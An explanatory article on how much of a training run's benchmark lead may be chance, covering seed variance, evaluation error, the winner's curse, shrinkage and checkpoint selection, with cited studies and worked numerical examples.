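# Choosing among a few training runs or model families when the measured advantage may be chance

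## What is being chosen, and what a score contains

Training a modern AI model is partly random. It starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a shuffled order, so two runs with identical settings produce somewhat different models. Developers therefore often have several candidates and must choose one, usually the one with the best score on some test. With only two to ten candidates, the best one may lead by chance. How much that matters depends on the source of the randomness and on how the developer plans to use the chosen model.

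### Four runs of one recipe

Suppose a developer trains the same language model four times and tests each finished model on the same benchmark, a fixed set of 1,000 questions with known answers. Run A gets 702 right, run B 710, run C 714 and run D 742. Run D scores 74.2 percent, which is 2.8 percentage points above run C.

A training run is one execution of a training procedure, from a given start to a finished set of weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). The recipe is everything people deliberately choose about training: the data, the architecture, the algorithm and its settings. The seed is a number that fixes a run's controlled randomness, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs A to D share a recipe and differ only in their seeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run. A model's lineage is the model plus the checkpoints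 and training stages it came from. A model family is a set of models that descend from one pretrained base model or belong to one developer's series. Reward means the number that training or selection tries to raise, including any score a developer uses to decide which model to keep. Here it is benchmark accuracy.

The standard deviation of a set of numbers is, roughly, their typical distance from their average; the four scores average 71.7 and have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole measurement many times, here with 1,000 new questions each time. For a model that gets a fraction p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.4 points for each of the four runs. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.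 Two models that tend to miss the same questions have positively correlated scores.

### Recipe effect, run effect, evaluation error

The cleanest notation for what a score contains comes from Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, who trained the language model BERT 25 times from different seeds. They write L(s) for the true performance of the model that seed s produces, meaning its average over the whole population of possible test items and not just the ones somebody collected. L̂(s), with a hat, is the score on the actual finite test. The average of L(s) over all possible seeds is θ. Any score then splits into three parts:

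L̂(s) = θ + [L(s) − θ] + [L̂(s) − L(s)]

The equation holds by definition. The term θ is the recipe effect, the recipe's average performance. The first bracket is the run effect, how much better or worse this run turned out than that average. Its standard deviation across seeds is the run-to-run spread. The second bracket is the evaluation error, the gap between the score on these 1,000 questions and the model's true performance on questions of that kind.

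The invented figures below show one way the four scores could have come about. A real developer sees only the column of scores.

| Run | Score | Recipe effect | Run effect | Evaluation error | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.2 | 71.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 71.1 |
| B | 71.0 | 71.5 | +0.6 | −1.1 | 72.1 |
| C | 71.4 | 71.5 | −1.2 | +1.1 | 70.3 |
| D | 74.2 | 71.5 | +1.5 | +1.2 | 73.0 |

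In this example, run D is the best of the four, but its true lead is smaller than its measured lead. Run C came second on the test but is actually the worst.

If the run effect and the evaluation error are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the variance of the score. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of single-seed benchmark results, likewise separates the variation that remains under a fixed trained model from the variation across training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) extends the method to several recipes for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a network's internal activity into separate features. The study trained four variants with three seeds each and divided the variance of 34 scores among the variant, the seed and the checkpoint measured. For two of the standard scores, the variant accounted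 for only 9 and 10 percent of the variance, so rankings of the variants on those scores mostly reflected differences in seed and checkpoint.

A developer deploys one particular checkpoint, so the run effect here includes whatever is truly good or bad about that checkpoint, and the checkpoint doesn't need a separate fourth term.

Part of the error in an evaluation score comes from which questions are on the test, and part comes from the model's answers, since a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and separates these two sources of error. Adding questions reduces both, while repeating the same questions reduces only the second. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance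 by a third, and no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives.

For a choice among candidates, part of this error is harmless. All four runs face the same 1,000 questions, so an easy draw raises every score and leaves the ranking alone. Miller's formula for the standard error of a difference puts a number on it:

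SE(D − C) = √(SE(D)² + SE(C)² − 2 · SE(D) · SE(C) · correlation)

If the two models' results on individual questions are uncorrelated, the lead of run D over run C has a standard error of 2.0 points. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1.4 points without further testing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows roughly what the two remedies achieve together on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems. For a model that scores near 50 percent, an ordinary comparison needs a gap of 11 points to pass the usual significance threshold. Comparing question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

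Wang also points out that retraining with new seeds and testing every model on the same questions does not show how much the scores depend on which questions were drawn. The spread among runs A to D therefore does not measure that dependence. Wang's terminology is awkward for the present purpose, though, because it groups the training seed with the randomness of answers under "prediction noise". Averaging over answers gives a more precise score for one model, while averaging over seeds gives a score for many models, of which the developer may intend to use only one.

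### Deploying, retraining and explaining

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses two products to illustrate the difference between choosing a model and choosing a recipe. The first is a medical instrument that sorts blood cells. Its maker trains a classifier once and sells it as part of the device, so the maker wants the most accurate classifier available, even if the algorithm produced it by luck. The second is a junk-mail filter that retrains itself on each user's messages. Its maker ships the algorithm, so every customer gets a new run.

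If the developer of runs A to D plans to deploy run D as it stands, they are in the instrument maker's position. The weights do not change after the test, so the deployed model keeps its run effect of +1.5. An advantage from luck in training is as useful here as one from skill. Only evaluation error can mislead the developer, and it inflated run D's lead. Run D scored 3.3 points above the average of the other three, but its true advantage over them is 1.8. The top score among several candidates tends to be too high for this reason. The lead still favors run D, so a developer with no other evidence should choose it.

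If the developer plans to train the recipe again, on fresher data or at a larger size, the run effect will not carry over, because it belongs to the old weights. A fifth run will score around 71.5 on average, whichever of the first four scored highest, so run D's lead is irrelevant to this decision. The developer's best estimate of that figure is the average of all four scores, 71.7. Reusing run D's seed is unlikely to preserve its lead once the data or network size has changed, because the same seed will then affect training differently.

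If all the runs used the same recipe, nobody would make much of this difference. It is easier to misread when the runs differ on purpose. If run D had used a new data filter and the other three had not, the filter would seem to have added 3.3 points, but the table above shows how the same scores can arise when the filter does nothing.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, ran that experiment on seven text-labelling tasks. For each task they trained the same network 100,000 times with different seeds, split the results at random into two nominal approaches, and compared the approaches one pair of runs at a time. A correct test for a difference between the approaches should raise a false alarm in about 5 percent of pairs. The standard significance test reported a difference in 11 to 34 percent, depending on the task. Reimers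 and Gurevych locate the error in the step from "this model is better" to "this approach is better". The test addresses only whether two particular models would differ on the whole population of data, and they often would. A significant result can therefore be sound for the instrument maker but worthless for the maker of the mail filter.

Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction between the artifact and the procedure, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) separates studies of a model instance from studies of the training procedures that generate such instances. The run effect should include whatever will differ the next time a model is trained. For the maker of the mail filter, variation due to the training data is also noise, because each user brings new data. A language-model developer who will reuse the same corpus can treat the corpus as part of the recipe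 and only its order as chance.

Choosing a recipe from small trial runs is the plainest case. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of training a small model on each of two datasets, then training the large model on the dataset whose small model scored higher. Nobody deploys the small models, so whatever luck they had is of no use. Further training from run D's checkpoint is a mixed case, because the weights carry over, but a developer has to measure how much of their advantage survives the next stage.

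Even a gain that repeats with every seed does not show why a model won, because a training recipe combines several choices and repeating the whole recipe does not separate their effects. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, re-examined five methods whose reported gains had been credited to orthogonality, which roughly means keeping certain directions inside the network at right angles to one another. They traced each gain to something else. One method, POET, had beaten a standard optimizer, but the released code stored that optimizer's numbers at low precision. With higher precision, POET's advantage in loss shrank from 0.031 to 0.009, and in longer training POET did worse than the optimizer. In another, StelLA, fixing the lengths of the directions raised accuracy by 2.1 points, and adding the right angles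 lowered it by 0.09.

A developer who adopts StelLA whole still gets its gain, but one who concludes that right angles help and builds them into a different system has learned the wrong lesson from a real improvement. Explaining a win therefore takes experiments that change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed. Runs A to D don't even have a deliberate difference to examine. A developer who looks closely at run D will certainly find something unusual, perhaps longer answers or an odd stretch early in training, but cannot tell from one lucky run whether it affected the score.

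### Why there are so few runs

The obvious remedy is to train each recipe many times, but this is expensive. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) calls the ideal comparison, with many trials over every source of variation, "prohibitively expensive" and says that researchers cut corners as a result. Sellam and colleagues needed about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips to train each of the 25 BERT models, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Heineman and colleagues note that training even several large models costs too much for most development work.

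One run per method is common. Hu and colleagues, who used three seeds for nearly all their own pretraining comparisons, remark that independent repetition is unusual at their scale and name two recent optimizer studies that compared models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with a single run each. Small budgets also lead to single runs at smaller scales. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses one run per configuration, although its largest model has only 344 million parameters, and notes in its limitations section that it does not estimate variation between seeds. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) packed ten experiments into one training run, with negligible interference between them. This saves a great deal of money, but all ten results come from a single draw of the run effect.

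With one run per recipe, the gap between two scores is the sum of the differences in recipe effects, run effects and evaluation errors, and the data can't separate the recipe effects from the run effects. A longer test shrinks only the evaluation error, which is also the only part that the usual error bar on a benchmark score covers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that they spent weeks interpreting differences between versions of a Greek-language model before they retrained one version with only the seed changed. The score moved by more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

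## How much identical training runs differ

The Greek-language model, whose score moved by 7.7 points when only the seed changed, is an extreme case. Another team trained a model three times and got scores within half a point of one another. The spread depends heavily on the stage of training and the kind of score, but surprisingly little on which source of randomness the researchers varied.

### Initial weights, data order, hardware and answers

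The seed fixes the initial weights and the data order, but the hardware adds some randomness too. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. Chips that add thousands of numbers in parallel don't always use the same order, so two runs with the same seed can gradually diverge. Randomness in a model's answers counts as evaluation error, and developers can remove it by having the model always output its most probable next word, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did when they tested their Greek models.

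To measure one source of variation, researchers hold the others fixed and train several times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* with 300-million-parameter language models, on hardware that repeats its arithmetic bit for bit. They trained five models under each of three conditions and measured the loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

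If the two sources contributed separately, their variances would add and the first figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to rule that out, because the 95 percent range for a standard deviation estimated from five values is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. But Kim and colleagues favor another explanation, that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the spread.

That reading would also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the initial weights or the data order matters more. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites two teams that found the weights matter more, while Bouthillier and colleagues found the reverse. Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single bit of the starting weights, and the finished networks disagreed with each other as much as networks from different seeds do. Jordan repeated the experiment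 and got the same result, although it depended on the length of training. If changing one bit has this effect, ordinary rounding differences probably do too, and a developer who keeps the seed but changes anything else is in effect using a new seed.

### Steady loss, unsteady benchmarks

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new language models for *PolyPythias*, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Together with five existing models, this gave ten runs per size. All used the same text and settings but different seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds. To find exceptions, the team looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on the four tests where every size did better than guessing. They found only two among the 50 runs,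 both at the largest size. These were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in loss during training).

Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers to many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the first run using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, that means the same answer to about 63 percent of the questions. Kim and colleagues made use of such differences by pooling the predictions of five 300-million-parameter models. The pooled predictions averaged 63.0 percent on three tests, compared with 58.5 percent for a single model. Pooling would not have helped if all five models had learned the same things.

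There is less evidence at 3 billion parameters. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained one baseline with three seeds on 21 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent over ten tests, but scores on individual tests varied more. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they ranged from 32.0 to 34.0. On BLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a near-identical ungrammatical one, they ranged from 79.7 to 81.3. One group of BLiMP items tests words such as "ever", which need a negative context, and on these the three seeds scored 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5. Each of these figures is an average over six checkpoints, so the final checkpoints alone would probably differ more.

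In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy differed by 2 to 4 points among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens when only the initial weights or the order of the data changed. He warns that a 2-point gain at that scale is often due to this random variation. His result is compatible with the steady average that Yamaguchi and colleagues found, because differences on single tests partly cancel when a developer averages ten of them.

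Loss is steadier than benchmark accuracy partly because it is measured on far more data. Kim and colleagues used 4 million tokens, while a benchmark may have a thousand questions. Each token also adds a graded amount to the loss, whereas each question is marked right or wrong. If a model gives the correct one of two options a 51 percent probability in one run and 49 percent in the next, its loss barely changes but its answer becomes wrong. Questions in a narrow group, like the BLiMP items on "ever", also depend on the same small piece of knowledge, so many can change together.

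The effect of model size is much easier to detect in the loss than in benchmark scores. On the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling a model from 300 to 600 million parameters lowers the loss by roughly 0.09, about ten times the run-to-run spread. On the three benchmarks, single models of the two sizes, with settings tuned for pooling, averaged 58.5 and 59.1 percent, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

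Although loss is a steady measurement, Allen-Zhu argues against choosing between architectures by loss alone, because some designs reach a low loss quickly by memorizing and then reason poorly. Some benchmarks are also uninformative at small scale, because every model is guessing and the best score is due to chance. All the PolyPythias models were at the level of guessing on four of the eight tests, and Allen-Zhu's models could only guess on a simple two-step reasoning task.

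### Lucky seeds on a finite test

If runs of equal quality answer many questions differently, their scores will differ on any finite test. Jordan argued that this accounts for nearly all the variation between runs in standard image classification. In the main experiment, Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Each run lasted 64 epochs, or passes through the training data. Average accuracy was 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The luckiest runs exceeded 95 percent, making over 10 percent fewer errors than average.

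Jordan then split the test images into two halves and found that runs that did well on one half were barely more likely to do well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The explanation treats every test image as a biased coin. Some images fool almost no run, while others fool most of them. Write εᵢ for the share of runs that get image i wrong. If a run's error on one image is unrelated to its errors on others, the variance of the score over n images is

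(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points in L̂(s), and the measured value was 0.149. The difference between the measured and predicted variances estimates how much the runs truly differ. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.033 points in L(s), so true differences made up about 5 percent of the variance in scores.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives the size of this noise in advance. The derivation relies on a regularity in trained networks: of the images that 30 percent of runs label "cat", about 30 percent really are cats. Take an image that a share q of runs call a cat. The coin-flip variance for it is q(1 − q). With probability q it is a cat and a share 1 − q of the runs are wrong; with probability 1 − q it is not, and a share q are wrong. The expected error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), exactly twice the variance.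 Averaged over the test, this gives

variance of the score ≈ error rate / (2n)

as long as the runs barely differ in true quality. Across 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10, the formula matched the measured spread closely. For a two-class test with 1,000 questions and the 28 percent error rate of runs A to D, it gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points. That would be about half the variance among those four scores, without any true difference between the models.

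Where Jordan's argument holds, training repeatedly to find a better seed wastes money, because the best run's lead comes from the particular questions in the test and disappears on new ones. A single run is then also representative of its recipe's true performance, though its score on a finite test is still noisy.

The argument also held for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where the true spread was 0.034 points. But Jordan found several conditions under which it failed. One was short training. After 4 epochs on CIFAR-10, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and the true spread was 0.52 points. Another was testing on images that differed in kind from the training images. On a set of sketches, the same ImageNet networks had a true spread of 0.257 points. Overly large training steps had a similar effect. Doubling the step size from its best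 setting raised the spread of scores only from 0.148 to 0.168, but it raised the true variance fivefold.

Language models seem closer to these exceptions than to the rule. Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, often goes through its data about once, and benchmark questions look unlike most of that text. The results above agree with Jordan in one respect, since PolyPythias runs of similar accuracy disagree on many questions. But they also suggest that pretraining runs truly differ. A test of 4 million tokens has little noise, so most of the 0.008 spread in loss that Kim and colleagues measured is probably real. The spread is small, though, so a developer would gain little by training a second model from scratch in the hope of better luck. For the usual benchmarks, it remains uncertain how much of the spread in scores is noise, because the pretraining studies above report it without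 Jordan's correction.

### Runs that succeed or fail

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can instead produce large real differences between identical runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points but a true spread of only 0.21. The larger model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points and a true spread of 2.08, so about 86 percent of the variance was real. Its best and worst runs were more than 15 points apart.

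Dodge and colleagues (2020) reported substantial gains from fine-tuning the larger BERT many times and keeping the best result, and Jordan's results agree for that model. For the smaller BERT, the same strategy gains almost nothing. The seeds that scored in the top 15 percent on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 points on another. The larger model's instability depends partly on how it is trained. Mosbach and colleagues (2020) suggested reducing it by training longer with smaller steps and raising the step size gradually at the start, so a large spread between runs may mean the training recipe needs fixing.

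The Greek study is one of the unstable cases. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for any one token, using three seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The limited number of test questions is unlikely to explain the gap, because the reported margin of error for 1,000 questions is plus or minus 3.4 points, and some of that error cancels when runs that answered the same questions are compared. The standard deviation across runs is 4.4 points, but with only three runs its 95 percent confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

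Two of the three runs scored 56.2 and 54.0 on logic questions and the third scored 35.6, which looks more like two kinds of outcome than ordinary scatter. The low run also left out the requested answer line on 41 percent of questions, against 10 and 3 percent for the others. Yet it reasoned in Greek as reliably as they did, and at similar length. The possible answers to the logic questions are true, false and unknown. In one version of the model, changing the seed cut the share of true statements it recognized from 84.7 to 17.3 percent without affecting the other two classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a drift toward answering "unknown", with no loss of reasoning ability. A score that depends on such a habit can drop sharply while most of the model's behavior stays the same.

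An average and a standard deviation describe this kind of outcome badly. Suppose a third of all runs score 8 points below the rest, which all score the same. The standard deviation is 3.8 points, but no run scores near the average. A developer who trains two equally good recipes once each will see an 8-point gap four times out of nine. A developer who trains one recipe three times and keeps the best run will end up with a failed one only once in 27 times. Extra runs are very useful in this situation, whereas on CIFAR-10 they did not help. But the one-third is only an assumption. A single failure in three runs is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1 to about 90 percent.

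Skills that appear suddenly are another likely cause of split outcomes. Networks sometimes begin to solve new examples of a task only long after they have learned the training examples, a pattern known as grokking. Allen-Zhu describes how a model trained on one-step and three-step reasoning problems, but no two-step ones, may learn the three-step kind at an unpredictable time. If training stops at a fixed point, some runs may have learned the skill and others not, so their scores on that task would form two groups even if their losses were close.

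None of the spreads above comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts at a task and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. There is reason to expect at least as much variation there, because the model's attempts are its training data, and a lucky discovery early on changes the data it learns from later. Allen-Zhu also notes that when reinforcement learning follows pretraining, it becomes unclear whether a gain came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or chance. A developer choosing among reinforcement learning runs should not use a figure from pretraining to estimate how much the runs would differ by chance.

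### Measured spreads and larger models

The spreads below are in percentage points, except for the loss. "SD" is the standard deviation, and "range" is the difference between the highest and lowest runs.

| Stage and model | Runs | Score | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 64 epochs | 60,000 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | SD 0.15, true SD 0.033 | Jordan |
| Pretraining, 14M to 410M | 50 | Four tests | Two outlying runs | van der Wal and colleagues |
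| Pretraining, 300M | 5 | Loss | SD 0.008 | Kim and colleagues |
| Pretraining, 1.3B | Several | Benchmark accuracy | Swings of 2 to 4 | Allen-Zhu |
| Pretraining, 3B | 3 | Average of ten tests | Range 0.5 | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Pretraining, 3B | 3 | BLiMP, overall | Range 1.6 | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Pretraining, 3B | 3 | BLiMP, "ever" group | Range 8.0 | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
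| Fine-tuning, smaller BERT | 1,000 | MRPC accuracy | SD 0.80, true SD 0.21 | Jordan |
| Fine-tuning, larger BERT | 1,000 | MRPC accuracy | SD 2.24, true SD 2.08 | Jordan |
| Fine-tuning, 36B | 3 | Greek reasoning tests | SD 4.4, range 7.7 | Kirouane and Petrocheilos |

The pretrained models in the table are tiny compared with the most capable current ones. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a larger experiment, in which Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, but those models are also far smaller than the most capable ones.

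It is unclear whether scale widens or narrows the spread. Longer training shrank the true differences in Jordan's experiments, and Yamaguchi and colleagues point to large batches of text as another steadying influence, since they make each update less random. But both outlying PolyPythias runs were at the largest size. If outliers were equally likely at every size, both would land there about one time in 27, so this is a weak hint that bigger models fail more often. Many recent models, including the one in the Greek study, also send each token through only a few of their parts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether that design amplifies the effect of the seed.

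The tests also change with scale. A very strong model may get nearly everything right on an older benchmark, which leaves its runs little room to differ. Its runs can differ more again on harder tests, where it still makes many mistakes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos apply their 7.7-point band to other model families only as an assumption, and a developer who applies a number from the table to a different model, stage or test is making the same kind of assumption.

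## Why the best of a few candidates looks better than it is

A model's score on a fair test is right on average. If a developer tested one model on many fresh sets of 1,000 questions, the errors in its scores would cancel out. But the highest score among several candidates is too high on average, because both quality and lucky errors help a candidate reach the top. Economists call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

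*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example in which three options are all truly worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

### How far luck alone puts the winner ahead

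The expected lead of the best of k equally good candidates over their average is c(k) times the standard deviation of the errors. Here c(k) is the expected value of the highest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The value for two is easy to derive because the higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. Two draws average zero and lie 2/√π, or about 1.13, apart on average, so the higher one averages 0.56.

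Real differences between candidates reduce the overestimate, because the best one then needs less luck to win. Smith and Winkler simulated this for three options. A program error made the overestimate too small in their original paper, so these figures come from their 2007 correction. When the true values are one standard error apart, the winner's score is still too high by 0.54 standard errors on average, and the best option wins 73 percent of the time. When they are two standard errors apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.21 standard errors, and the best option wins 92 percent of the time.

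### How much of a lead to keep

Suppose the true performances of the candidates have standard deviation τ, and each score adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true differences:

h² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of a candidate's true lead over the average is its measured lead times h². This holds for every candidate, whatever its rank, so the winner needs no further correction for having won. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. Before anyone sees the scores, the best of k candidates has

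expected measured lead = c(k) · √(τ² + σ²)

expected true lead = h² · c(k) · √(τ² + σ²)

To apply this to four runs like A to D, a developer needs values for τ and σ. Let τ, the true spread, be 0.5 points, perhaps known from earlier runs of a similar recipe. The developer can estimate σ by counting the questions on which one model is right and another is wrong. Suppose any two of the models differ on 100 of the 1,000 questions. If the two are equally good, each of those 100 questions is equally likely to move the gap between them up or down by one question. The gap then has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 questions, or 1 point. If the two models' errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, then σ is 1/√2, or about 0.7 points.

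The reliability is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third. The winner's expected lead over the average of all four runs is 1.03 × 0.87, or about 0.9 points, of which about 0.3 is real and 0.6 is luck.

Either more runs or a longer test would help. The best of ten runs would have an expected true lead of 0.44 points. Testing the original four runs on 4,000 questions would give 0.42 points and would usually cost far less than training six more models.

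In this calculation, σ covers only the error that the models do not share, because shared error does not affect their leads. A developer who mistakenly uses the ordinary standard error of 1.4 points gets a reliability of 0.11 and expects a lead of about 1.6 points. If they saw a lead of 0.9 points, they would credit the winner with only 0.1 points of real advantage, a third of the right amount.

Run D leads the average of all four runs by 2.5 points. With a reliability of one third, its estimated true lead is 0.8. But 2.5 is nearly three times the expected lead, and four scores would scatter this widely less than one time in 100 if the assumptions were right. The developer should therefore suspect that the true spread is larger than 0.5. They could estimate it from the scores, whose variance is 3.0. Subtracting the error variance of 0.5 leaves 2.5, which gives a reliability of 0.83 and a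 true lead of 2.1 points for run D. But four scores are a weak basis for this estimate. The 95 percent range for their standard deviation is 1.0 to 6.5, so the reliability could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.99. In the invented breakdown of these scores at the start, the true lead was 1.4.

Reliability also depends on whether the developer is choosing a trained model or a recipe. Suppose that four recipes, trained once each, have a true standard deviation of 0.5 points, that the run-to-run standard deviation is also 0.5, and that the total variance of the measured scores is 1.0. If the developer will deploy the winning model, the run effect counts as a true difference, so the reliability is (0.25 + 0.25) / 1.0, or one half. If the developer will retrain the winning recipe, the run effect is noise and the reliability is one quarter. A measured 1-point lead therefore corresponds to an expected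 true lead of 0.5 points in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

This is usually no reason to reject the winner. As Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse*, the decision can be sound even though the estimate is too optimistic. For experiments with two treatments, *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two overestimates, one relative to the winner's own true value and one relative to the true value of the best candidate. The first minus the second is the regret, which is the performance lost by not picking the best candidate. In the example with four runs and a true spread of 0.5, the two overestimates average 0.6 and 0.4 points, so the regret averages 0.2 points. Regret depends only on which candidate the developer picks, and in the paper's simulations, picking by the uncorrected scores worked best.

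Shrinkage can reverse the order of candidates that were tested with different precision. Suppose one run answered only 100 of the questions and scored 3 points above average on them, while another answered all 1,000 and scored 1 point above. With a true spread of 0.5 points, the reliability of the short test is about 0.05. The first run's expected advantage is then 0.14 points and the second's is 0.33, so the second run ranks higher after shrinkage.

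### A measured case with shared errors

AutoML programs try many kinds of model on a dataset and keep the best. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) investigated why their program, Orcetra, had appeared to beat two established competitors on 57 percent of 513 datasets. Orcetra had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score, while its competitors had chosen their models using other data and used the test data only once.

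Zhang and Zhao first estimated how much choosing the best of K candidates inflates its score, using the common formula σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the ordinary standard error of one score. With K = 40, the formula gave an average of 1.30 accuracy points, which they treated as an upper bound. They then reran the search on some of the datasets and scored each candidate on both the test data and a separate validation set. On average, the highest test score was only 0.27 points above the test score of the candidate that did best on the validation set.

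Zhang and Zhao's main explanation is that all candidates faced the same test rows and so shared most of their error. The formula also overestimates the expected maximum. For 40 candidates, √(2 ln K) is 2.72, but the expected maximum of 40 independent draws is 2.16, and the rerun searches tried a median of only 16 candidates, for which it is 1.77. Those two adjustments would lower the predicted 1.30 to roughly 0.85. Zhang and Zhao acknowledge that part of the remaining gap arises because the formula measures the winner's excess over an average candidate, while the experiment measured it over one that was already good.

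On two thirds of the datasets the bias was exactly zero, usually because the same candidate won on both sets of data. This is expected when the candidates are different kinds of model and their true differences are large compared with the noise. On the other datasets the bias could be large, up to 3.25 points. Runs of one recipe are much closer together than Orcetra's candidates, so the small average bias can't be assumed to apply to them. Selection explained only a small part of Orcetra's apparent success. Its share of wins fell by about 25 percentage points under fair conditions, and the selection rule accounted for 4.8 of those points. Most of the rest came from its extra computing time.

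### Choosing a checkpoint within one run

Developers also choose among the checkpoints of a single run. Neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so they share most of their quality and most of their errors. If the scores of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the expected lead of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Twenty checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 give an expected lead of 0.59 standard deviations, about the same as two independent candidates. This is only a rough guide, because in a real run the correlation falls as checkpoints get farther apart.

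The lowest loss can be a poor guide to the best checkpoint when the development set, the data set aside for making such choices, is small. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether patients qualify for clinical trials, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 2,233 patient-trial pairs. Those pairs came from only 15 patients, so they carried much less information than 2,233 independent cases. In one run, the loss swung between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint.

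The noise made little difference in the two cases Ibrahim and colleagues checked. Most of their larger models had their lowest loss at step 400, but two runs had theirs at step 200 and then scored poorly. When the team later tested the step-400 checkpoints of those two runs, accuracy changed by +0.30 and −0.14 points. A bad pick does little harm if the neighboring checkpoints are about equally good.

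The rule did worse when Ibrahim and colleagues trained their smallest model without a medical starting point. It selected checkpoints with a loss close to 0.69, which is what guessing between two answers gives, although accuracy on the development set later rose to between 65 and 67 percent in some runs. The selected checkpoints averaged 54.3 percent on the test, below the 56.5 percent a model would get by always answering "eligible". The researchers kept to their rule and did not test the later checkpoints, so it is unknown whether those would have done better on new patients.

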